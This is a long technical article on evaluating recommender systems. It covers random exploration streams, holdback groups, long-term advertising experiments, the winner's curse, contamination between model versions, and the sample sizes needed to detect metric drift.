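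Random data alone would not have been enough either. When the team switched off the pull between the two models on a set of Yahoo music ratings, the score on random test data hardly changed, from 0.684 to 0.683, but the score on ordinary data fell from 0.654 to 0.629. A recommender has to work on ordinary data because that is mostly what it will face.

In a live test on 10% of Kuaishou's traffic, ConAlign raised the number of daily users by 0.069% and a measure of seven-day retention by 0.029%. The 95% confidence intervals narrowly exclude zero. Total watch time showed no clear change. The test covered the whole system, so it cannot separate the effect of the random data from that of the new design.

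### Can developers do without random actions?

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) argues that developers can break a feedback loop without making random recommendations. A recommender's old data influence its new data only through its current estimates of what users like. Developers know those estimates, so they also know the probability of every recommendation. If they weight each observation by one over that probability when they retrain, the weighted data are on average free of the loop.

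This is inverse-propensity weighting again, which requires every possible recommendation to have a probability above zero at every step. Many recommenders violate this by design. For instance, some never show a user the same film twice. Krauth and colleagues therefore developed CAFL (causal adjustment for feedback loops). When a recommender cannot show a user a film today, CAFL uses that user's response from a time when it could. This gives unbiased results under three assumptions.

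- Recommending an item to one user does not affect how anyone rates anything else at that moment. This fails when users share videos with each other, or when items on a page compete for attention.
- Users respond to a given recommendation in the same way at all times. Drift breaks this assumption, as with the weekend visitors in Kim's shop.
- Every item had some chance of reaching every user at least once. An article that the news site never features fails this condition.

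Article B satisfies the third assumption because of its first 100 visitors, but CAFL's estimate for it would still be about 2%. Weighting only changes how much each existing observation counts, and improving the estimate would take more observations of B.

The evidence for CAFL comes from simulations. In one with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, while an earlier correction by Pan and colleagues reduced it to 1.90. But the simulated recommender was already more random than most companies would accept. It gave each of a user's top 100 items ten times the weight of any other item, so the other 900 still received nearly half of all recommendations. In the two other simulated environments, a model trained on uniformly random data still beat CAFL in most cases.

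Real systems often choose actions with no randomness. eBay displays messages such as "In 12 carts" next to its products, and its production system always ranks a given set of eligible messages in the same order. *Stageboost* (2026) describes how the company's engineers had to run randomized trials, in which each eligible message had an equal chance of appearing, to train a model that personalizes the choice. Reweighting the production log could not have replaced these trials, because the production system had zero probability of choosing the alternatives.

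Developers who already use an adaptive method with some randomness, such as Thompson sampling, have a better case for doing without a separate stream. If they log each propensity at the time, inverse-propensity weighting stays unbiased even though the propensities depend on earlier results, because the cancellation holds for each visit given everything that happened before it. In the worked example, the random stream shows each article on 1% × 1/20 = 0.05% of all requests. An adaptive policy that kept every article's probability at or above 0.05% would collect at least as much data on each one, and might lose fewer clicks.

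Thompson sampling has no such floor, however. If an article's probability falls to one in a million, it gets about 10 of the 10 million daily visits. Each of those visits has a weight of a million, so a single click moves the day's estimate by 10 percentage points. The simplest way for the developers to add a floor would be a random-action stream, in which the system chooses uniformly among articles on 1% of requests.

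Pinterest now explores in a more directed way. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note that when a system severely underrates new content, it collects so little data on it that reweighting the log is "not sufficient". They add a bonus of α/√(1 + β × impressions), which shrinks as a pin gets more exposure. On Related Pins, a simple version of the bonus raised engagement with little-explored pins by 3.12%, and a more elaborate one added a further 5.32%.

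The bonus sends traffic to pins that lack data, and the company sends little of it to pins that nobody is likely to want. But the bonus isn't random. At any moment, a pin is either certain to appear on the page or certain not to, so its propensity is one or zero and the log can't be reweighted to evaluate a different policy. To measure how much users value new content, Pinterest runs a separate experiment in which one group sees only content that predates the experiment.

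## Holding users back from changes for months or years

A random action affects one request, and the user's next request goes back to the policy. It can show developers what someone would click on today, but not how a year with a different product would change that person's habits. To find that out, an operator has to keep the same people on the alternative for the whole year, which is the purpose of a holdback group.

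### Assignment, duration and release

Operators often choose the group with a hash, a calculation that turns a user's ID into a number that looks random but is the same every time. If the news site's hash gives each reader a number from 0 to 999, readers with numbers 0 to 9 can form a 1% holdback group. They stay in it on every visit, and new readers join it at the same rate. The site should also add a fresh random seed to the calculation, because otherwise the group could consist of people who were together in an earlier experiment, which might still affect their behaviour.

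Some holdback groups are denied only one feature. Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* (2022) suggests withholding the feature from 1% of users and comparing them with the other 99% after several months. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* describes a *cumulative holdback*, which withholds all changes shipped during some period so that the company can measure their combined effect.

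*Introducing Holdouts* (Coleman, 2021) says that every team at Facebook measured its work this way. At the start of each half-year, a team typically set aside 1–5% of people and did not give them anything it launched in the next six months. GrowthBook, which sells experimentation software, describes a similar cycle at X, where product teams added features for six months and spent the following quarter measuring the result. By then, the next holdback had begun. When a holdback ends, its members get all the changes that shipped, which ends the comparison.

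The comparison should include everyone originally assigned, even people who have stopped using the product. Otherwise a change that drives people away can look harmless, because the people who left are not counted.

Holding back a feature that connects two people also affects users outside the holdback group. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes a design in which such a feature must stay off if either person is in the holdback group. A 5% holdback therefore turns the feature off for about 5% of everyone else's connections.

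### Long records from advertising

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of ads in the newsfeed, the main list of posts. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to test whether ads make the service less valuable to the people who see them. In spring 2022 they asked users in 13 countries whether they would deactivate their accounts for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount between $5 and $100. The researchers later made the offer for real to a random few of those who accepted, which gave users a reason to answer honestly. From 53,083 answers, they estimated the amount at which half of users would refuse.

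That sum was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them, a difference that is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $3.06 due to ads to a gain of $1.25, so the study rules out a large loss of value but not one of 5%. Yet users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. A company would conclude that ads do clear harm if it judged them by time spent, but not if it judged them by this survey. The holdback allows a fair comparison on either measure, but someone still has to decide which measure matters.

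The survey could reach only people who still used Facebook. If ads had driven away those who hated them most, the answers would understate the harm from ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of this. The median time since joining was more than 11 years in both groups and differed by 11 days. Five of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research. The result also applies only to removing ads for one person while nearly everyone else on the network still sees them. If Facebook dropped ads for everyone, its content and the businesses that advertise there would change.

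Google used long experiments to study *ad blindness*, users' learned habit of ignoring ads. If a search page shows more ads, clicks on ads may rise at once because there is more to click. Over the following months, people may learn to ignore them. The click count combines both effects, and the immediate one is often much larger. It also varies with the season and with other updates to the page, which can hide the learning completely. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that they found it basically impossible to adjust for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment in two ways instead.

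- *A period of identical treatment at the end.* After one group has seen extra ads for several months, Google gives both groups the same ads. The pages are now alike, so if the first group still clicks less, its members must have learned to.
- *A fresh comparison group every day.* Each day, Google draws a new set of browsers from a pool that otherwise gets the ordinary ads, and gives them the extra ads for that day only. They see the same pages as the long-term group but have had no time to learn. Google can therefore follow the learning while it happens, without waiting for the experiment to end.

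Across ten changes to ad load and ranking, users' willingness to click on ads moved gradually towards a new stable level. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that it depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, and that good ads made them more willing to click on later ones. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. A short test could have supported the opposite decision, because extra ads earn money immediately and users take longer to learn to ignore them.

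The internet radio service Pandora measured a slow effect of this kind. From June 2014 to April 2016, it assigned listeners to nine groups, each with 1% of its audience, and a control group with 10%. The nine groups combined three, four or six ad breaks an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Listeners kept the same assignment for 21 months, though this was not strictly a holdback because every group heard some ads. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results for almost 35 million people.

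By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening on Pandora by 2.1%. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months before it levelled off, and an experiment of a month or two could have underestimated it threefold. About 40% of the lost listening came from people who had stopped using the service, at least for that month, so an analysis of active listeners alone would have missed that share.

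An effect that grows over 15 months could mean that listeners reacted slowly to the ads, or that something outside the experiment, such as better rival services, made everyone less patient with ads over time. Google's daily comparison groups can separate these explanations, but Pandora's fixed groups can't. A second Pandora experiment, which covered more than seven million users over 18 months, makes the slow reaction more likely. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that the effect on listening again took more than a year to settle. The effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months, so the right length for an experiment depends on the outcome being measured, even within one product.

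Goli and colleagues also tried to answer the same questions without the experiment, using ordinary differences in how many ads people heard. Those methods suggested that more ads would reduce the number of paid, ad-free subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased it.

### How often short tests mislead

Advertising may be a special case. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that a change rarely helps in the short run but harms in the long run, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft looked for an experiment whose result had switched from significant in one direction to significant in the other, and found none.

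The reversals that companies have found mostly involve quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer penalties for material such as clickbait. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook saw a similar recovery over a year when it sent people only the notifications it considered relevant.

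A short test can get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong. When Pinterest tested badges, they raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Pandora's test showed the right direction from the first month, but a decision about ad load also depends on the size of the effect. Goli and colleagues' estimates imply that an extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 0.6% in the first month and 2.1% in the last. If the extra ad were profitable only when it reduced listening by less than 1%, Pandora would have judged it profitable after a month and unprofitable after a year.

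The evidence that reversals are rare is also weaker than it looks. Two months is short compared with Pandora's 15 months. Sigerson and colleagues add that companies usually run long experiments only on their most important changes, and that teams tend to stop tests early when the effect is very large, especially when it is bad.

### Why winning experiments don't add up

A company with thousands of short tests could add up the effects of everything it launched instead of using a cumulative holdback. According to Martini, an economist who used to work at LinkedIn, the total is usually implausibly large, or the growth it implies never appears in the company's figures.

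One reason is the *winner's curse*. Suppose a company tests 100 features, each of which raises sales by 0.5%. Each test has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and the company launches a feature only if its estimate is significantly above zero, which here means above 0.98%. About 17 features pass. Because the cutoff is nearly twice the true effect, a feature passes only if luck inflates its estimate, and the average estimate among the 17 is 1.25%. The company adds up these estimates and reports a gain of 21%, although the true gain is 8.5%.

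The overstatement comes from counting only the features that passed, not from a mistake in any single test. If the company averaged the estimates for all 100 features, the luck would cancel out. Testing 1,000 features wouldn't help, because the company would launch about 170 and still overstate the gain two and a half times. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) similarly find that running more tests at Netflix only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Larger tests do help. With four times as many users per test, about 52 of the 100 features would pass, and their average estimate would be 0.69%, or 1.4 times the truth.

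A cumulative holdback compares people who have all the launched changes with people who have none. This avoids the winner's curse because the company reports that single result whatever it is, rather than choosing which results to count.

### Correcting past experiments instead

A sceptic of holdouts might reply that statisticians can correct the sum of the effects measured in separate experiments. Datadog sells a tool that it says can estimate cumulative impact without a holdout. Such corrections use experiments a company has already run, so it doesn't have to hold any users back from changes.

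The usual method pulls each estimate towards the average effect of the company's tests. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, uses this formula:

corrected effect = w × estimate + (1 − w) × μ, with w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true effects across the company's tests, and τ is the standard error of the individual test. If the average true effect is zero and σ and τ are both 0.5 percentage points, then w is one half, and an estimate of 1.2% becomes 0.6%. This works because 0.6% is the average true effect of all features with an estimate of 1.2%. Launching only features with high estimates doesn't change that average.

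Kessler applied the method to tests that Amazon ran in 2023. The corrected total was nearly 60% smaller than the plain sum. The correction also changed each product group's share of the total, raising one group's by about 40% and cutting another's by about half. In simulations, the correction reduced the error unless the true effects varied more than twice as widely as the company had assumed.

Kessler's method shrinks equally precise estimates by the same proportion, so it would also halve the estimate for a real breakthrough. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Meta that leaves very large estimates almost unchanged. Chou and colleagues avoid assumptions about the spread of true effects by splitting the users in each experiment. They pick the winner with one part and measure its effect with the other, so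 the luck that helped it win doesn't inflate the measured effect. This introduces a small error in the other direction, because each choice is based on fewer users.

Airbnb is the best-known case of a company checking the summed gains from its experiments against a holdback. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) presents a correction for such sums, which estimates the bias and subtracts it. GrowthBook reports that Airbnb's plain sum was twice the holdback's estimate and the corrected sum was 1.3 times that estimate. If the holdback showed a gain of 1%, for example, the experiments would have added up to 2%, or 1.3% after correction, so the correction would have removed about 70% of the excess. But GrowthBook sells holdback tools and gives neither the number of experiments nor a margin of error, so its ratios are only a rough guide.

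The remaining 30% could have several causes. The correction may have been too weak, the holdback group may have received some of the benefit indirectly, or the features may have interfered with one another. Kessler assumes that effects add up, as do Mudd and colleagues, but Spotify gives an example in which they don't. Two features that each seem worth 2% might be worth 1.5% together, because one changes the layout that the other relies on. If the company tested them at different times, neither test could detect this interaction, and no correction of the separate results could recover it.

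Slow effects are a bigger problem. At Pandora, even a perfect correction for noise would have recovered only the true one-month effect, which was about a third of the final one. Because the correction pulls estimates towards zero, it could have moved the one-month estimate further from the long-term effect. Companies try to forecast late effects from early ones, and Sigerson and colleagues report that simply using the early effect on a measure as the estimate of the late one is often hard to beat. But a forecasting rule learned from changes to notifications can mislead when applied to ranking, and a company needs at least some long experiments or holdbacks to find out whether its rule works.

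Corrections also leave out changes that never went through an experiment, such as a bug fix, a new supplier of content or a model's nightly retraining. A holdback can measure the effect of these changes, but only if the software withholds them from the held-back users. If a server upgrade speeds up the site for everyone, its effect largely cancels out when the two groups are compared.

Corrections are therefore good enough for a company that mainly wants to compare teams or budget for next year, as long as its features take effect quickly and independently of each other. The company still needs an occasional holdback to check that they do. Spotify suggests that a team running five experiments a quarter probably doesn't need a formal holdback, while an organization running hundreds does. Holdbacks are also a burden to engineer, because every team has to keep its changes away from the same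 people for months, and one team's mistake can spoil the comparison for the rest.

### Drift and learned models

A cumulative holdback can separate the effect of a company's changes from drift in the outside world. Suppose the news site keeps 1% of its readers off all changes for a year. Their visits fall from 10 a month to 9, perhaps because of a dull news year or a new competitor, while everyone else's rise from 10 to 10.5. The changes therefore added 1.5 visits a month. Without the holdback group, the site would have seen only the rise of half a visit and missed two-thirds of the effect.

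The site can't tell from the gap of 1.5 visits which change caused it. One redesign might have added 3 visits while a new ad format reduced visits by 1.5. To separate these effects, the site would need a holdback for each change, or a design like Pandora's, which varied the number of ad breaks and their length independently. With that design, Goli and colleagues found that listeners cared mostly about the total number of ads per hour and only slightly preferred shorter, more frequent breaks.

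Ads and features stay the same until someone changes them, but a learned model changes whenever it retrains. If the news site withholds a new model from its holdback group, it has to decide what to do with the old one. It could freeze the old model, but that model would grow stale, and after a year the gap between the two groups would combine the benefit of the new model with the decay of the old. It could keep retraining the old model on everyone's data, but the old model would then also learn from what the new one showed. If it retrained the old model on the holdback group alone, the model would have only 1% of the data and might do worse for that reason. Sigerson and colleagues list treatments that keep evolving among the open challenges for long experiments.

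Twitter avoided this problem because a reverse-chronological timeline has no ranking model to grow stale. A medical holdout also avoids it if doctors treat the group without any score. Both designs measure the value of having a model at all, but developers need a different comparison to learn whether the latest retraining made the model better or worse.

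## How a holdback group stops being a clean comparison

A company has to run a new model and the old one at the same time to find out whether the new one is better, and the two can then affect each other. *Contamination* is any way that the new system, or the users who get it, affects the group meant to be independent of it. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start but doesn't keep them separate afterwards. Contamination affects a random-action stream less, because its actions are chosen at random regardless of what the models have learned from each other. But users' responses to those actions still depend on what the policy showed them before.

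### Learning from each other's data

Many companies train every version of a model on one log of all users' behaviour, so each algorithm's measured performance depends partly on data that its competitor produced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

Suppose the news site gives half its readers a greedy algorithm and the other half an exploring one, which picks an article at random on 10% of visits and is greedy on the rest. As before, the true click rates are 5% for article A, 6% for B and 4% for random articles, and the estimate for B is stuck at 2%.

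| Training data | Greedy algorithm's click rate | Exploring algorithm's click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 5% | 5.8% |
| Shared | 6% | 5.8% |

With separate data, the greedy algorithm never shows B again, while the exploring one discovers B and gets 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 4% = 5.8%. With shared data, the greedy algorithm learns about B from the exploring algorithm's random visits without needing any of its own. It wins the test, so the site launches it for everyone. The random visits then stop, and the algorithm never again shows the next good article that has an unlucky start.

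Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, simulated a similar comparison over two million rounds, with 11 items whose click rates ranged from 5% to 15%. When each method learned only from its own data, Thompson sampling did best and epsilon-greedy came second. When the methods shared data, epsilon-greedy came last and the purely greedy methods did very well.

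Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove when such reversals happen for several standard algorithms. Sharing data makes the worse algorithm look better if it explores too little, but doesn't change which one looks better if it explores too much. As a check, they propose that the company gradually move traffic to the apparent winner. If the average result over all users falls, the company has probably picked the wrong algorithm. On the news site, the average would fall once too few readers had the exploring algorithm for it to rescue unlucky articles.

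Shared data can also make a model worse. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which one model uses information that the other lacks. Suppose the news site's new model has data on who subscribes and features long articles only for subscribers, who like them. The old model lacks this data. It learns from the shared log that long articles get many clicks, so it features them for everyone.

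### How large the bias can be

Brennan and colleagues describe symbiosis bias with a simple model. Let γ₁₀ be the benefit that users of the new algorithm (1) get from data produced by users of the old one (0), and define γ₀₀, γ₀₁ and γ₁₁ in the same way. If half the users have each algorithm and both algorithms train on all the data, the error in the measured effect is proportional to

bias = ½ × (γ₀₀ − γ₁₁ + γ₁₀ − γ₀₁)

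Suppose training on data from the old algorithm adds 1 percentage point to either algorithm's click rate, and training on data from the new one adds 3. The bias is then ½ × (1 − 3 + 1 − 3) = −2 points. A full launch would add 2 points through better data, but the test shows none of this gain because both algorithms learn from the same mixture of data.

The team also simulated 100 users, 1,000 items and four algorithms. With shared data, the tests' estimates of how often users would take up an algorithm's recommendations were usually wrong, and in the worst cases nearly ten times too high. The error often shrank as more users had the algorithm, which suggests that the smaller group had been benefiting from the other group's exploration.

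Brennan and colleagues analyzed a test on a recommender with millions of users. The test boosted recently published content in randomly chosen countries. Users in the other countries also began to consume more of this content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of the boosted countries. In the boosted countries, overlap made almost no difference. Leakage through training data would produce this pattern. But the analysis compares countries before and during the test, so other trends that similar countries share could explain part of it.

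### Memorized engagement at Pinterest

A frozen model no longer learns from the shared log, but its inputs may still change with what other versions discover. Pinterest's Related Pins has a component called Memboost, which memorizes how well each result did when it appeared beside a given pin. Liu and colleagues define its score as

score = log((actions + α) / (expected actions + α))

Actions are a weighted count of clicks, saves and similar responses, and the expected number depends on where on the page the result appeared. The constant α keeps a few early clicks from having a large effect. With α at 10, a result that gets 200 actions when 100 are expected scores log(210/110), or about 0.65. In the original design, the system added a multiple of this score to the result's ranking. Later, the ranking model used the underlying counts as inputs.

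Suppose a new version under test shows users a good pin that the current version ranks too low. Users save it, its Memboost score rises, and the current version starts to show it too, so the test understates the new version's advantage. A holdback group with a frozen ranking model would benefit in the same way from pins that the new model brought to users' attention, and so would look better than it should.

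Memboost could also hide harm, because it reinserts high-scoring results that the rest of the system no longer returns. A change that loses good pins might therefore not look bad in a test. Liu and colleagues present leakage into the control group as a theoretical possibility and did not measure it. Pinterest accepted the risk because Memboost raised engagement so much. Gudmundsson and colleagues note that a similar leak could make Pinterest's newer tests of exploration understate the gain.

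### Amazon's query-randomized experiments

If every user benefits from what a service learns, comparing users can't show what that learning is worth. Amazon's search engine ranks products partly by their past click rates for each query, and all versions of the engine normally share those rates. Musgrave, Han and Gupta (2023), in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*, therefore randomly assigned queries, rather than users, to two versions. For example, everyone who searches for "desk lamp" might get the new version and everyone who searches for "running shoes" the old one. What the new version learns about desk lamps then affects only searches for desk lamps.

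They used both designs to test a method that ranks new products higher while their click rates are still uncertain. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Change in purchases | Users randomized | Queries randomized |
|---|---|---|
| All products | −0.02% (−0.21 to 0.17) | +0.66% (0.28 to 1.03) |
| New products | +0.48% (−0.24 to 1.21) | +2.21% (0.23 to 4.19) |

The intervals don't overlap for any product, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the designs. A team that had randomized only users would have concluded that exploration had no benefit.

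Randomizing queries makes the interval for all purchases about twice as wide. A few popular queries account for much of the traffic, which makes the results noisier even after adjusting for each query's earlier record. The design also misses effects on the same person's later searches for other things, and some learning still leaks through measures such as a product's total clicks. It doesn't work for a feed that recommends videos without a search.

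### Friends, departures and deleted cookies

Users can also spread the effects of a change from one group to the other. Li and colleagues mention people who respond to posts that friends with the new version have liked. If the new version finds better posts, held-back users get part of the benefit, so the comparison understates that benefit. When both groups buy from the same limited stock, the comparison can instead overstate the benefit, because users with the better version can leave less for the other group.

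The comparison becomes distorted when people leave the two groups at different rates. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) describes an advertising test in which a new layout raised net revenue per user by 2.2% after two weeks. After three months the old layout was clearly ahead, because the new one had driven more users away.

A company that looks only at the remaining users can mistake such a loss for a gain. Suppose a group has 50 readers who visit 20 times a month and 50 who visit twice, an average of 11 visits. If a change drives away ten of the occasional readers, the average among the rest rises to 12, although total visits fall. Even if the holdback group and the group that received the change lose equal numbers of users, the comparison can be misleading because, as *The Online Laboratory* (2010) points out, different kinds of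 people may be leaving each group.

Counting everyone originally assigned solves this problem only if the company can still recognize them. Many websites recognize a visitor by a cookie, so someone who deletes it is treated as a new visitor and randomly assigned again. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists unstable cookies among the problems encountered at Microsoft.

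Suppose half of the news site's readers delete their cookies once during a year and are randomly reassigned when they return. Nearly all of those who were in the 1% holdback group move to the majority, which gets the new version, and about as many majority readers replace them. By the end of the year, about half of the holdback group has already used the new version. Assigning people by account instead of by cookie avoids this.

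### A system tuned to the majority

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a broader problem that they met at the games platform Roblox. *Algorithm adaptation bias* is the gap between what a test measures and what a full launch would do:

bias(ρ) = measured effect when a share ρ of users has the new version − effect of a full launch

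When ρ is small, the new version runs in a system that has adapted to the old one. Creators still design for the old ranking, most training data come from the old version, and a multiplayer game may not have enough players in the test group. Roblox introduced a new thumbnail format in two phases. It found no significant effect in the test before each phase but measured a gain after each launch, perhaps because creators had redesigned their thumbnails. Changes to ranking also did better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other things may have changed after the launches, so these cases are weak evidence of the size of the bias.

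After a launch, the holdback group is a small minority, and the system adapts to the version that everyone else has. Suppose the news site's writers tailor their headlines to whichever layout most readers have. Readers visit 10 times a month if everyone has the old layout and 11 times if everyone has the new one, so the true gain is 1 visit a month. The figures below assume that visits change in proportion to each layout's share.

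| Readers with the new layout | Visits with the old layout | Visits with the new layout | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 9.6 | 10.65 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 11 | 1.8 |

A small test before the launch measures less than a third of the actual gain, and a small holdback afterwards measures nearly twice as much as the actual gain. The even split comes close to the actual gain because its two errors almost cancel. Zheng and Zhao recommend running a phase with a 50/50 split and checking whether the effect grows as more users get the new version. During that phase, however, half of all users have the worse version.

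A frozen holdback can look even worse if nobody maintains it. Pinterest faced the problem that Sculley and colleagues describe, in which correcting a faulty input harms a model that has adapted to it. Its engineers had to know about a correction in advance so that they could retrain the ranking model and release the two together. A company may not do this for a version that only 1% of its users see. Each correction could then widen the gap between the groups, and the company would credit the new version with the difference. *SQR* (2018), which proposes rules for staged rollouts, reports that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything from them.

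### What the remedies remove and what they cost

The main remedies are meant to stop the two versions from learning from each other. The table applies Brennan and colleagues' model to the earlier example, in which better data are worth 2 points.

| Design | Gain the test finds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 0 points | Hides the gain |
| Separate training data | 1 point | Each version has half the data |
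| Clusters of similar users | 1.6 points | Much less statistical power |
| Users and content split together | 1 point | Half the data and half the content |

In a *data-diverted* experiment, each version trains only on its own users' data. This stops the leak, but both versions learn less than they would after a full launch. An old model with only a 1% holdback to learn from would be at a disadvantage, so the company can give each version its own 1% of users and leave everyone else out of the comparison. The comparison is then fair, but it measures how well both versions work with very little data. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that separating the data can make an experiment differ from what happens after launch.

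A compromise is to share only some records. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose an advertisement and bid for the space to show it. Its filter keeps another model's record only if the model in training would have made a similar choice and bid. In simulations, the best filter kept 22% of the other model's records. The study compared the resulting policy with a reference trained without interference. It was about a third closer to that reference than a policy trained on separate data, and far closer than one trained on all the records.

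In a later live test for one advertiser, the cost per click in local currency was 19.6 with the reference model, 9.7 with shared data, 10.7 with separate data, and 20.0 and 24.9 with two filters. The filters look better, but the test lasted only three days and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The reference model was also frozen, so it couldn't adapt to changes in the market.

*Cluster randomization* assigns whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one version. The 1.6-point figure in the table is based on the assumption that 80% of what helps an algorithm serve a user comes from that user's own cluster. If that share were below 50%, separate training data would do better than clustering. Clustering can also keep friends in the same group, which separate training data can't do.

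Clustering makes the estimate less precise. Brennan and colleagues estimate that the standard error grows by about √(users/clusters), so grouping a million users into 10,000 clusters would make it ten times as large. This is close to the worst case because it treats each cluster as a single observation. In their simulations, clustering generally removed less bias than the other two designs, but it did not create a new error by shrinking the training data.

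A *co-diverted* experiment splits both users and content, so that each group of users sees only its own share of the content. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* to test whether showing more new and little-known videos on a large short-video platform helps those videos find an audience. If only the training data were separate, a video discovered by one group could still spread to the other. The shares have to match, for example 5% of users with 5% of the videos, because 5% of users could hardly explore the whole collection.

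Over three months, 48% more videos in the exploring group reached at least 10,000 positive interactions after the exploration phase. The team often kept all of a creator's videos in the same group, so it could also measure some of the adaptation that an ordinary test misses. Creators in the exploring group went on to make more videos that found an audience. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a similar test that divided a collection of new videos into ten slices and gave one slice to 6% of users, which provided fewer viewers per video than a full launch would.

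Limiting the content also makes the product worse. In a separate four-week experiment, Su and colleagues hid part of the collection from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. If having less content harms one version more than the other, the comparison between them is wrong again. A co-diverted holdback that lasted for years would also give users of both versions a worse service the whole time.

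## How large the stream must be and how fast it detects drift

Including a request or person in a random stream usually involves some loss, so an operator will want to keep the stream small. How small it can be depends on its purpose. To detect a change in a rate, an operator needs enough observations to tell the change from chance, and that number doesn't depend on how many users the product has. To train a new model, the operator should hold back more people as the population grows, because more people then benefit from each improvement.

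### Observations needed to detect a fall

Suppose that 5% of the visits in an online shop's random stream used to end in a purchase, and that the true rate has fallen to 4.5%. The shop has so much earlier data that it knows the old rate p almost exactly. The rate it measures from n new visits has a standard error of

s = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The usual test raises an alarm when the measured rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from the old one, which happens by chance 5% of the time. After a fall of size d, the measured rate varies around p − d. It crosses the alarm line 80% of the time if p − d lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line. The fall therefore has to equal about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

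n ≈ 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

For the shop, this is 7.85 × 0.0475 / 0.005², or about 15,000 visits.

| Share of traffic in the stream | Days needed at 100,000 visits a day | Days needed at 10 million visits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 150 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 3 | 0.03 |

A large shop should still wait about a week, because people buy at different rates on different days.

Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many visits. If the shop compares the stream with a group of the same size instead of a rate it already knows, it needs about 30,000 visits in each group. If it shows 20 page designs at random and wants to detect the fall in one particular design, it needs 15,000 visits to that design, or 300,000 in total.

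Repeat visits also provide less information than visits by new people. If each person visits m times and the correlation between their visits is ρ, the required number of visits grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For a holdback group whose members each visit ten times, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the required number, to about 28,000.

### Why daily checks need a different test

The calculation above assumes that the shop tests the data once, after 15,000 visits. If it instead tests the accumulated data every day and raises an alarm at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% after ten checks and 25% after twenty. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) points out that anyone who keeps checking this way will eventually get a false alarm, and that the error rate can more than double within 10,000 observations.

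*Always valid* p-values keep the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level whenever the user decides to stop. As an analogy, suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the rate has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1 and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The user can therefore check the gambler's wealth as often as they like and raise an alarm if it reaches $20.

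In the version that Johari and colleagues use, the wealth is a likelihood ratio averaged over many possible sizes of change. For roughly normal data it is

wealth = exp(½z² × k / (1 + k)) / √(1 + k), with k = nτ² / (p(1 − p))

Here z is the distance from the old rate in standard errors, and τ is the typical size of change the shop expects. If τ is half a percentage point, the shop needs at most about 29,000 visits for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. That is about twice as many as before, because z must now reach about 3.1 instead of 1.96.

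Johari and colleagues compared sequential and fixed-length tests on more than 40,000 past experiments from a commercial testing platform. The sequential test sometimes finished sooner than a fixed test of ideal length, but it could need two or three times the sample. But the ideal length depends on the size of the effect, which nobody knows in advance. When the fixed test's length was based on an assumed effect that was off by 30% or 50%, the sequential test was typically much shorter.

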